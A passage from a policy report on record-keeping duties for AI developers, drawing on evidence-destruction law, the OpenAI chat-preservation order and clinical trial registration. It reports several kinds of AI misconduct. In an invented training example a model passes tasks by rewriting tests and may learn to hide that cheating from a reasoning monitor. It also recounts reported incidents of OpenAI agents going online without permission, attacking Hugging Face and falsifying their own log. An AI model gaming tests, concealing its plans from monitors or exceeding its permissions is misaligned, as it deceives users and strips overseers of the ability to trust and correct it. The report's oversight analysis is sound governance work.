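Destroying evidence can also be a crime. In October 2001, as the energy company Enron neared collapse, managers at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, urged staff to follow the firm's document policy, which called for destroying files it no longer needed. Staff shredded large quantities of paper even after the SEC had begun asking Enron questions, and stopped only when the SEC subpoenaed Andersen. A jury convicted the firm in 2002. The firm had all but ceased to exist by 2005, when the Supreme Court unanimously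 overturned the conviction because the trial judge hadn't required jurors to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

The law used against Andersen made it a crime to persuade others to destroy documents. Congress responded to the scandal in 2002 with 18 U.S.C. 1519, which applies directly to anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The statute also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" an investigation, so the investigation need not have begun. A developer's employee who rewrote a test log before an expected FBI visit could go to prison. However, the statute requires intent to obstruct, so a company that erases old logs on its usual schedule with no investigation in mind does not violate it. The statute also does not require companies to keep logs.

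### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission to build AI products, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their journalism, and the best evidence was in users' conversations. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

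In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop these deletions. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May the company still hadn't told her whether it would. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

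Law360's *OpenAI* reported OpenAI's objection that the publishers wanted it to keep all data regardless of relevance. District Judge Sidney Stein left the preservation order in place in June. He thought it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they have been using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If so, a sample of the remaining chats would be misleading because the deleted ones would differ from them.

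OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI disobeyed the order by continuing to delete logs, and that over a million of the 20 million sampled conversations had to be replaced as a result. An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026). In its August reply, the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according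 to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

The motion also alleges that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations into an unsearchable form. OpenAI had told the court that it had no tool for searching such logs for particular content, but the publishers say it had already run such searches for its own purposes. Whoever is right, arguing for two years about whether a company can search its own files is a poor way to obtain evidence. Rule 17a-4 avoids much of this by requiring brokers to keep records that they can readily find, download and transfer, and a retention duty for AI developers should include the same requirement.

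### Keeping records and protecting privacy

The order affected a very large number of people with no connection to the lawsuit, some of whom had told ChatGPT things they wanted erased. OpenAI restricted the saved chats to a small, audited legal and security team. Wang later ordered it to hand over the 20 million sampled conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports her finding that OpenAI had not shown how this would endanger its users' privacy, given the removal of those details and a court order restricting use of the data. Such precautions make it less likely that hackers will steal the conversations, but they don't rule it out as deletion would.

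The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than their purpose requires, and gives people a right to have data erased in many circumstances. That right doesn't apply where EU or member-state law requires the organisation to keep the data. An American judge's order doesn't qualify for this exception, although a separate exception for legal claims may cover some foreign lawsuits.

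A retention duty in an EU statute would therefore fit the GDPR more easily than an emergency order from New York, provided it was no broader than necessary. For AI safety it could be quite narrow. Transcripts of a developer's own tests, checkpoint version numbers and the reasons for a release seldom contain customers' personal data. Customers' conversations are more difficult. A developer could keep those linked to a suspected incident and delete the rest on schedule, but it would then lose the evidence of any incident that nobody had noticed in time.

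Wang had no such rule to apply, so she had to choose between letting OpenAI destroy possible evidence and making it keep almost everything. Legislators can choose better because they can decide which records matter before a dispute arises.

### Why a legal hold can come too late

A legal hold prevents future deletion but cannot recover data that has already been deleted. OpenAI deleted two training datasets of pirated books, Books1 and Books2, before the copyright litigation began, according to JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved*. The company said it deleted them because it wasn't using them. When the authors suing it asked for more detail, it successfully claimed that its discussions with its lawyers were privileged. Unless the authors can show that OpenAI already expected to be sued when it deleted the datasets, the deletion breached no duty to preserve evidence.

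The ChatGPT order had the same limit. Wang issued it more than 16 months after the Times sued, and it covered only data that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted from then on. The publishers argue that OpenAI's duty began when they sued, if not before, and that the company deleted billions of conversations in the meantime. The order also could not preserve conversations under zero-data-retention agreements, because OpenAI never stored them.

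After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August asking it to preserve eleven categories of material (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). These included everything about the unreleased model involved, any notes that AI agents had left for future versions of themselves, and any staff complaints about safeguards during testing. The attorneys general warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to sanctions for spoliation if a lawsuit followed. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

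Some of the most important evidence was weeks old. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, and that staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents going online without permission. If OpenAI had deleted its internal logs after 30 days, as it does with deleted chats, it would have lost the records of the first sightings before the attack on Hugging Face, and the records of 27 June a week before the attorneys general wrote.

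OpenAI evidently kept enough records to describe both episodes in a technical report that August. But if the staff on call didn't write down why they let the evaluation continue, their reasons won't be in any of the eleven categories.

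## Recording training decisions

People who train a model make judgements for months, such as whether to add a dataset, what to reward the model for, and whether a warning is serious enough to stop the run. Software usually records what they changed, but not why.

### What software logs and what only people know

A training run starts from a configuration, a file of settings such as the mix of data and the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Version-control software stores every edit to this file and to the training code, along with the time and the account that made it. Other systems log which version of each dataset the run used, how the model scored during training, and how long each chip ran, which is used to calculate the total computing power. Developers want these records anyway to restart crashed runs and compare runs, so a duty to retain them would probably be enough.

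A person has to supply the rest, including why the team changed a dataset, reward or safeguard, what else it considered, who approved the change, who objected, and which results the approver had seen.

AI has made these reasons harder to capture. By May 2026 AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Between March and August, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person still approves that work but doesn't have to understand it. It quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. When an agent makes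 a change, the approver's only reason may be that the tests passed. The approver should record even that, because an investigator would want to know that nobody looked further.

### A reward change on day 41

Suppose a developer spends 80 days training a model to write software. The model attempts programming tasks, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to favour attempts that earn a higher reward. The reward, T, is 1 if the finished code passes the task's tests and 0 if it doesn't.

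On day 41 an engineer checks 500 attempts and finds that in 30 of them the model passed by rewriting the tests. It had usually described this plan in its written reasoning, where monitoring software could detect it. The team lead therefore wants to change the reward to

R = T − M,

where M is 1 if the monitor finds a plan to cheat and 0 if it doesn't. A model that cheats openly now earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that fails honestly. But a model that cheats without mentioning it earns 1 − 0 = 1, the same as one that solves the task. A second engineer points this out and suggests locking the test files instead, which would take nine days. The lead decides that the run can't wait. By day 50 the monitor flags only 2 attempts in 500. Either the model has nearly stopped cheating, or it has stopped writing about it.

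| Question | Entry made on day 41 | What the developer can recover a year later without the entry |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Reward changed from T to T − M | The exact change, from the saved configuration |
| Why? | The model rewrote the tests in 30 of 500 attempts | Perhaps a short note attached to the edit, such as "fix cheating" |
| What else did the team consider? | Locking the test files, with a nine-day delay | Probably nothing |
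| Who objected? | The second engineer, who said the model might learn to hide its cheating | The engineer's memory, if investigators can find the engineer |
| Who decided, and on what evidence? | The team lead, after reading 10 of the 30 attempts | The account that restarted the run, but not what the lead had read |
| Can the team undo it? | Yes, from the day-41 checkpoint; review on day 50 | Only if someone happened to keep the checkpoint |

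The entry would take perhaps ten minutes to write. On day 50 the team should add the new result below it and leave the original text unchanged.

A year later, a customer discovers that the model has been rewriting tests and reporting success. If the developer kept the checkpoints from days 41 and 50, investigators can check whether hidden cheating rose after the change by giving both versions the same 500 tasks and comparing the test files before and after each attempt. They could also resume training from day 41 with the old reward, which would give better evidence of the cause but could use up to half the computing power of the original run.

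However, no experiment can show whether the lead knew about the risk, and by then the lead and the second engineer may sincerely remember the warning differently. Whether the lead knew affects the remedy as well as the blame. A team that didn't know its reward encouraged concealment needs more expertise, whereas a team that knew and wouldn't wait nine days needs a different schedule, or a manager who can impose one.

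METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, mentions the risk in this example. It lists questions that the people overseeing a company's risks should be able to answer, including whether the company has trained against its models' written reasoning in ways that might make the models harder to monitor.

### Which checkpoints to keep

Checkpoints take up far more space than decision logs. A checkpoint that can only run the model needs about 2 bytes per parameter. One that can also resume training includes the training software's running averages and, in a common set-up, needs about 14 bytes per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, the two checkpoints would take up about 2 and 14 terabytes respectively.

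If the software saves a full checkpoint every hour for 80 days, it produces 1,920 checkpoints, which take up 26,880 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, roughly what cloud companies charge for ordinary storage, keeping them all would cost about $6.5 million a year. Keeping 20 would cost about $67,000 a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of a $100 million training budget. Slower archive storage is much cheaper.

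Requiring developers to keep every checkpoint would be wasteful, but a developer could easily keep those from immediately before and some time after each logged decision, plus one from the end of each training stage. METR's template already has developers run light evaluations after each stage of later training and whenever effective computing power doubles, so these would be convenient times to save a checkpoint. The developer would also have to keep the code needed to run the saved checkpoints, and could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each one to show later that nobody had replaced it.

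The security risk of keeping old checkpoints is more serious than the cost of storing them. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has a working copy of the model, and a checkpoint from before safety training may help with requests that the released version refuses. Developers should encrypt old checkpoints and store them offline, even though investigators will then have to wait longer to use them.

### A record of who could have said no

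Rosenbacke and colleagues want a developer to complete a record before it acts on any consequential decision. The record would identify who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. It should also show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. Staff would later add what happened. The challenger should be someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead. The second engineer in the reward example might not qualify if the team lead writes the engineer's performance reviews.

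An independent supervisor inside the company would read the whole record, while the public would see a summary that named the decision's owner. The supervisor would not reveal who challenged a decision, so that junior staff could object safely, but the record would name anyone who overrode a warning. A public summary of every routine change to a training run seems excessive and would attract competitors' attention. A public summary makes more sense for a release or a decision to let agents work unsupervised.

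Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how many decisions they recorded and how many of those were challenged, changed or stopped. They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative. That number would be useful, though a manager could inflate it by proposing something extreme and then agreeing to a compromise.

One proposal is a register of AI agents that keep running on standing instructions. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. The system that monitors the agent would log the agent's actions, because an agent can falsify its own log, as an OpenAI agent did in July 2026.

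The evidence for these proposals comes mostly from analogy. The paper collects fifty older mechanisms, such as the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory. It asserts that signing records doesn't slow down surgeons, pilots or judges, but offers no measurements. Three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. No experiment has compared AI teams that keep such a record with teams that don't, though a developer could run one fairly cheaply.

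### Reports on how much research AI does

A decision log would help someone investigating a particular model. Governments also want to know how quickly AI is automating AI research, because this could speed up progress while weakening human oversight of it. Chan and colleagues, whose 22 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that governments consider requiring standardised reports to officials and third-party auditors. These could cover the share of research contributions that AI produces, where developers use AI in high-stakes research decisions, and how they decide to expand its use. They argue that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover developers' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to measure.

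*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has a more detailed plan. It would make developers file confidential quarterly reports with the federal government and give them four business days to report a material change in how far they had automated their research. The plan is modeled on the quarterly and prompt reports that listed US companies file with the SEC. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, covered ARI's disclosure plan in October, when a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

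The filings would rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that AI uses for autonomous research and the share of its output that a human examines. A developer's own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' work the AI replaced, would only supplement these. Developers would also report whether their human review met a fixed test of meaningful oversight, which requires, among other things, that AI produce work slowly enough and in small enough amounts for a supervisor to assess it properly. The test is a sensible addition because staff could glance at 90% of an AI's output and understand very little of it.

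Quarterly filings would probably have revealed the jump from 1% to 26% at Anthropic while it was happening. They wouldn't have revealed the reward change in the invented example, because a person made it and it altered no measure of automation. But ARI would also require developers to keep internal records, let examiners inspect them when a filing raised questions, and penalise developers that failed to retain them. The blueprint doesn't specify what the records must contain, so a regulator would have to decide whether they must include the reasons for training decisions.

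### What developers promise and what they do

Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the July 2026 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must explain how the company decided whether to continue developing and deploying its models. If Anthropic began using a sufficiently risky model internally between reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

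The policy also provides for a form of recorded dissent. Staff comment on the draft report's weaknesses, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this feedback before they approve the report. They then send the feedback and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. This is better than most of what the law requires, but it applies only to a periodic assessment. The rules for Risk Reports set no deadline for recording an individual decision, so a report could describe a decision from memory months after it was made.

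Once its models cross its threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic plans to run further checks, using AI to analyse critical development activities for security threats, concerning behaviour by insiders, and training data or processes that conflict with its published constitution for its models. The AI could do this well only if staff and software had recorded those activities. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

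METR's template shows that a company's framework could promise little about recording the reasons for its decisions. METR based the template mainly on the EU Code and doesn't present it as a recommendation. A company that adopted it would keep descriptions of its model, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years. It would "track" key risk decisions and the justifications for some of its choices, but might not have documentation of them ready. It might therefore start writing its explanation of the day-41 decision only after an official asked for one.

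Outsiders know much less about what developers do in practice, and what they do know is mostly anecdotal. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described the steps by which companies adopt AI and placed Anthropic at the third, where automatic reviews check the work and people handle only exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues observe that nothing in this process requires documentation that humans can understand. They also quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". On such days, that employee couldn't write a good record of their work even if the law required one.

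### Too many decisions to log

Researchers make hundreds of small choices a week, often in chat messages or conversation, and a company may soon run thousands of AI agents at once. If staff had to record every choice, they would fill in entries without thinking or stop experimenting.

Legislators can limit the duty to certain companies and decisions. ARI's plan combines the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a test of whether the developer has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI wants the regulator to review the computing threshold regularly and eventually replace it with one based on what models can do.

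A reasonable rule would require developers to record any decision to change the data, reward or safeguards of a model they intend to release or use widely in-house, and any decision by a manager to override a written objection. Small experiments would be exempt. If an 80-day run involved 40 such decisions and each took ten minutes to record, recording them all would take less than seven hours.

A team might divide a large change into small ones to stay below the threshold. Bodkin and colleagues' definition of a "contribution", the unit of work they want auditors to examine, would prevent this. It covers any meaningful piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, whether it took one edit or hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the results are accountable for all of it.

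Auditors can use the automatic logs to check whether the decision log is complete. Suppose an auditor picks 20 qualifying changes at random from the version-control system and asks for the entry for each. If staff skipped 10% of the entries, the chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

A threshold will still miss decisions that nobody recognises as important. OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand the significance of the first sightings of their agents online. No rule could have made them write a thoughtful entry about a danger they hadn't noticed. Investigators will depend on the automatic logs in such cases, so developers should keep those logs even for changes that need no written reason.

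### Entries written for lawyers

An engineer who knows that a prosecutor may read the log will write carefully and may record nothing useful. A badly designed form would allow an entry like "The team considered all relevant risks." Worse, the log might change the decisions themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

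The paper therefore proposes that reviewers judge how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out. Reviewers would ask whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. The team lead in the example could pass this test by explaining why a nine-day delay was worse than the risk of concealment, even if that judgment proved wrong. The paper says this would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

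ARI's plan would protect developers from penalties for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect those that correct their own filing errors in good faith. But complying with the federal rules would give a developer no immunity under state law, so a customer harmed by the coding model could still sue and try to use the day-41 entry as evidence. As long as entries can be used this way, companies will write them defensively, and some will move the real discussion to phone calls, as the bankers moved theirs to WhatsApp.

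Specific questions make evasion harder because others can check the answers, such as how many of the 30 attempts the lead read and whether anyone objected. Even a bland entry records who approved the change and when. Leads may also make better decisions if they expect to be questioned. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify an automated system's output.

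Their own proposal, the comprehension audit, would test more than the written record. An independent auditor would choose a contribution and question the people responsible, who couldn't use AI to answer. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, work on the contribution would stop until somebody could. Lawyers could polish a written entry much more easily than they could prepare an engineer for an hour of technical questions about a reward function the engineer doesn't understand.

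### A target for spies

A rival company or foreign government that stole a decision log could learn which training methods worked and which failed without paying for the experiments. An attacker could also search the log for weaknesses that staff had noticed but not fixed. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore keep the evidence out of the public summary.

Under ARI's plan, the government would receive mostly aggregate figures, hold them under security controls and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Public summaries would cover only safety, evaluation and oversight. Anyone who stole the government's files would learn how much research a company had automated, but not its training recipe. Examiners who needed the underlying log could read it at the company.

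A developer can also keep most of the training recipe out of the log. The day-41 entry could refer to the new reward by its version number and leave the formula in the code system, which the company already has to protect. Some risk would remain, because the reasons and objections are informative in themselves, and a thief could read them far more easily in one place than across thousands of messages.

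A misaligned model that could read the log would learn which kinds of cheating its trainers had noticed and which they had decided to tolerate. Developers should therefore keep the log out of training data and on a system that models in training cannot reach.

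## Clinical trial registration

A decision log records what people knew when they acted. Medical researchers must commit themselves earlier, by publishing what they will measure before they know the results, and must later publish those results even if they are disappointing. After two decades of this system, researchers register their plans far more reliably than they report their results.

### Missing trials and switched outcomes

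A team that finds no benefit from a drug may never publish its trial. If ten teams test the same drug and only the three with good results publish, doctors will think the drug works reliably. Goldacre's *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015) called the failure to publish trials a long-standing global problem that harms patients.

A published trial can also mislead. Trials measure many things, such as deaths, heart attacks and days in hospital, and researchers who choose which to emphasise after seeing the data will often find a lucky success. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than a placebo on any one measure. If a trial has 12 independent measures, the chance that the drug looks better on at least one is

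1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 0.26,

or about one in four. The figure is usually lower in real trials because the measures overlap. Researchers call this practice outcome switching. The manager in the invented case did something similar by setting aside the first 200 runs after seeing the failures.

Outcome switching is common. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 27 studies that compared researchers' plans with their publications. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome, the main measure by which researchers judge a treatment.

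### From the first patient to the results

The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and belongs to the US National Library of Medicine. A trial's sponsor, usually the company or university that initiates it, enters the trial's purpose, its design, who can take part, and the outcomes it will measure. The primary outcome should be specific, such as deaths from any cause within 30 days, so that readers can detect a later switch to deaths within 90 days.

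US law requires the sponsor to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Nobody can learn much about the results of a years-long trial in three weeks. The same grace period would defeat the purpose of registering AI tests in advance, because a developer can run hundreds of them in an afternoon.

The sponsor can change the entry later, and the registry keeps the old versions with their dates. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome. CONSORT, a widely used set of guidelines for reporting trials, allows this if they declare and explain the change. The dated history lets a reader catch researchers who switch outcomes secretly, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so.

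Results are generally due one year after the "primary completion date", the date of the last participant's final measurement for the primary outcome. The sponsor submits summary tables to the registry, whether or not a journal accepts the paper. A company seeking approval for a new product can postpone the deadline, and any sponsor can ask for an extension for good cause.

### The journals' condition and the law

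Medical journals acted before most legislators. From 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication in its members' journals. Researchers had to register a new trial before enrolling the first patient, whereas US law allows up to 21 days after enrollment. This gave researchers who wanted to publish in a leading journal a strong reason to register, and editors could reject papers on unregistered trials without needing inspectors or courts.

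The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) made registration and results reporting legal duties for many trials of drugs and medical devices. A "final rule" clarifying which trials the law covered took effect almost ten years later, in January 2017. The law exempts early safety trials of drugs, among others. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 15% of registered studies that began in the six years after the rule took effect seem to fall under the law.

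The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can fine a sponsor for each day it remains in breach. By 2026 the maximum was $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*.

### What the public sees and what inspectors see

The registry contains trial plans and aggregate results. The underlying evidence is in the source records, the original documents on each participant, such as clinic charts, laboratory printouts and signed consent forms. Under ICH E6, the international guideline on good clinical practice, each entry should be attributable, meaning a reader can tell who made it, and contemporaneous, meaning staff write it when the event happens. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible.

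Source records also show where staff departed from the plan. *A Protocol for a Feasibility and Acceptability Study*, the plan for a dental-health trial, requires staff to address every deviation in the participant's source documents and report it promptly to the funder and the ethics board.

| | Public registry | Source records |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The sponsor or lead researcher | Staff who saw the patient or took the measurement |
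| When | Within 21 days of first enrolment; results a year after primary completion | At the time of the event |
| Who can read it | Anyone | The sponsor's monitors, auditors and government inspectors |
| Duties involved | Reporting | Recording, retention and on-request |

In the United States, researchers testing a new drug must let FDA inspectors see and copy patients' records on request, and must generally keep those records for two years after the drug's approval. An inspector can compare the records with the reported totals and find a death that the researchers left out, which a reader of the registry could not do. The public can still use the registry to check whether researchers reported what they promised to report, without seeing anyone's medical history. AI developers could divide their evidence in a similar way, keeping transcripts in-house for inspectors.

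### Did registration make results more honest?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

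Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the primary outcome had not been on record, the researchers might have presented that measure as the main finding, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

This is suggestive, but Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish cause. Because registration coincides exactly with the later period, the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Routine heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an advantage, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Also, by Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 later trials had begun receiving funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of the researchers probably registered well after they had started.

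The evidence from cancer research is less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (2009) found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, even after allowing for sample size and industry sponsorship. That study was also observational, and researchers may have been more willing to register trials they expected to succeed. Registration may well have restrained some researchers, but nobody has measured how many.

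### Checking the registry against the journals

In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues tested whether anyone used the registry to catch switched outcomes. For six weeks in late 2015, they read every trial in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT. They compared each paper with the plan its researchers had written before the trial began. If no such plan was public, they used the last version of the trial's registry entry from before the start date.

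Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction. The researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes but only 55% of their secondary ones, and had added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

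Some editors defended the changes. One journal told the team that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and another suggested that switching was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. COMPare took no position on whether a particular change was misleading. It counted undeclared changes, whatever the motive, and accepted changes that researchers had declared. The team declared two outcomes that it added during its own study.

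COMPare shows that registration alone doesn't stop switching, even in journals that publicly promise to prevent it. It can't show whether registration reduces switching, because it had no comparison group of unregistered trials. Checking was also slow, taking the team between one and seven hours per trial. The editors could have demanded an explanation before publication, when the researchers badly wanted their approval, but apparently seldom did.

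Inconsistency extends beyond outcomes. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found that 74% of the late-stage trials it studied from prominent journals had at least one discrepancy between the results in the registry and those in the paper.

### Late and missing results

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify with results due under the final rule by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (41%) had reported on time and 2,686 (64%) had reported at all. The on-time reporting rate had stopped improving in mid-2018. The team estimated that the government could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but found no sign that the FDA had taken any action.

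DeVito and colleagues suggest that the lack of enforcement explains the poor compliance. They couldn't test this, because no group of sponsors faced real penalties. Deliberate concealment probably explains only part of the poor compliance. Companies have the most to lose from a bad result, yet their odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-industry sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31% reported on time. Califf and colleagues cite interviews in which trial staff complained mainly of confusion about the requirements and how to submit results. However, once a company's trial was overdue, it was more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported, as one would expect if a minority of companies were hiding results.

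Recent figures are only slightly better. The FDA announced in April 2026 that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. DeVito and colleagues found a share of 36%, but the two analyses chose their trials differently, and King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the FDA didn't disclose what period it had examined. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that results took more than a year to post on average, even for studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024.

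The European Union also requires results within a year and allows fines. Yet only 21% of public-sector trials that ended in France in 2021 had results in a registry within three years, compared with 69% of private-sector trials, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

### What a letter can do

The FDA usually begins with a warning letter, called a pre-notice, and can follow it with a formal notice of noncompliance. Sponsors who received a pre-notice took a median of three weeks to post their results, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says*. But the biotech company Acceleron, whose results were two years late when it received a pre-notice, took no action for another eight months. In April 2021 the FDA sent it the first formal notice under the law, and Acceleron submitted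 its results the next day.

Other sponsors seem to have responded to the notice. In the following week, 91 other or newly compliant trials appeared in the count of reported results, the highest weekly total until then, according to TranspariMED. There was no control group, so something else may have contributed to the surge, but it's hard to believe that Acceleron's timing was a coincidence.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It could have measured how well reminders work by writing to a random half first and to the rest a month later.

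The FDA has been much more reluctant to go further. In July 2026 its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight recipients of formal notices and no fines. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

Campaigners had asked the agency to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, publish them, and fine sponsors who ignored them. The FDA (2024) agreed to publish them, and had already posted all the earlier ones in December 2023. It refused the other two requests because its staff must read confidential documents by hand to decide whether the law covers a trial, and because a sponsor can demand a hearing and then appeal twice. It also said that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few breaches of the registry rules. This is hard to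 reconcile with DeVito and colleagues' figures unless the FDA mostly inspects the more diligent sponsors. Fewer than 5% of its pre-notices came from inspections or complaints. The agency found most suspected breaches by analysing data, and outsiders can do some of this analysis too. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?* names sponsors with overdue trials because, it says, the FDA doesn't track compliance publicly.

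### Why plans fared better than results

Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) allow a fair comparison of registration and results reporting, because the same researchers must give the same funder both a plan and results. Between 2019 and 2022, at most 18% of these trials were registered late, but only about half had results posted on time, according to figures cited in *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*.

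The most likely reason is that researchers register a trial when they still want a journal to publish it and don't yet know whether the results will embarrass them. By the time results are due, they may have spent the grant and moved to another project, and the only incentive left is the threat of a fine, which nobody has ever had to pay.

The editors' condition had limits, however. *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* examined 953 trials published in 2016 and 2017, most of them not covered by FDAAA, and found that 52% of surgery trials and 43% of nutrition trials were unregistered. The trials appeared in 254 journals, many of which presumably didn't require registration, and a condition of publication works only if researchers can't easily publish elsewhere.

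Even an unenforced law may be better than none. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about 90% of the due trials sponsored by these universities had no results on the registry. The law required results to be posted for almost none of those trials. In DeVito and colleagues' study, only 36% of trials lacked results, although some of the British teams may have published theirs elsewhere.

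The registry's software saves each version whether or not the sponsor wants it to, so the dated history needed no enforcement. Legislators writing rules for AI should automate whatever they can and make the remaining duties a condition of something the developer still wants, such as permission to release a model. A daily fine is a poor substitute if the regulator must go to court to collect it. New York's fine for developers that fail to file a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, less than a tenth of what the FDA can charge, so it will need to be much easier to impose.

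## Recording safety evaluations

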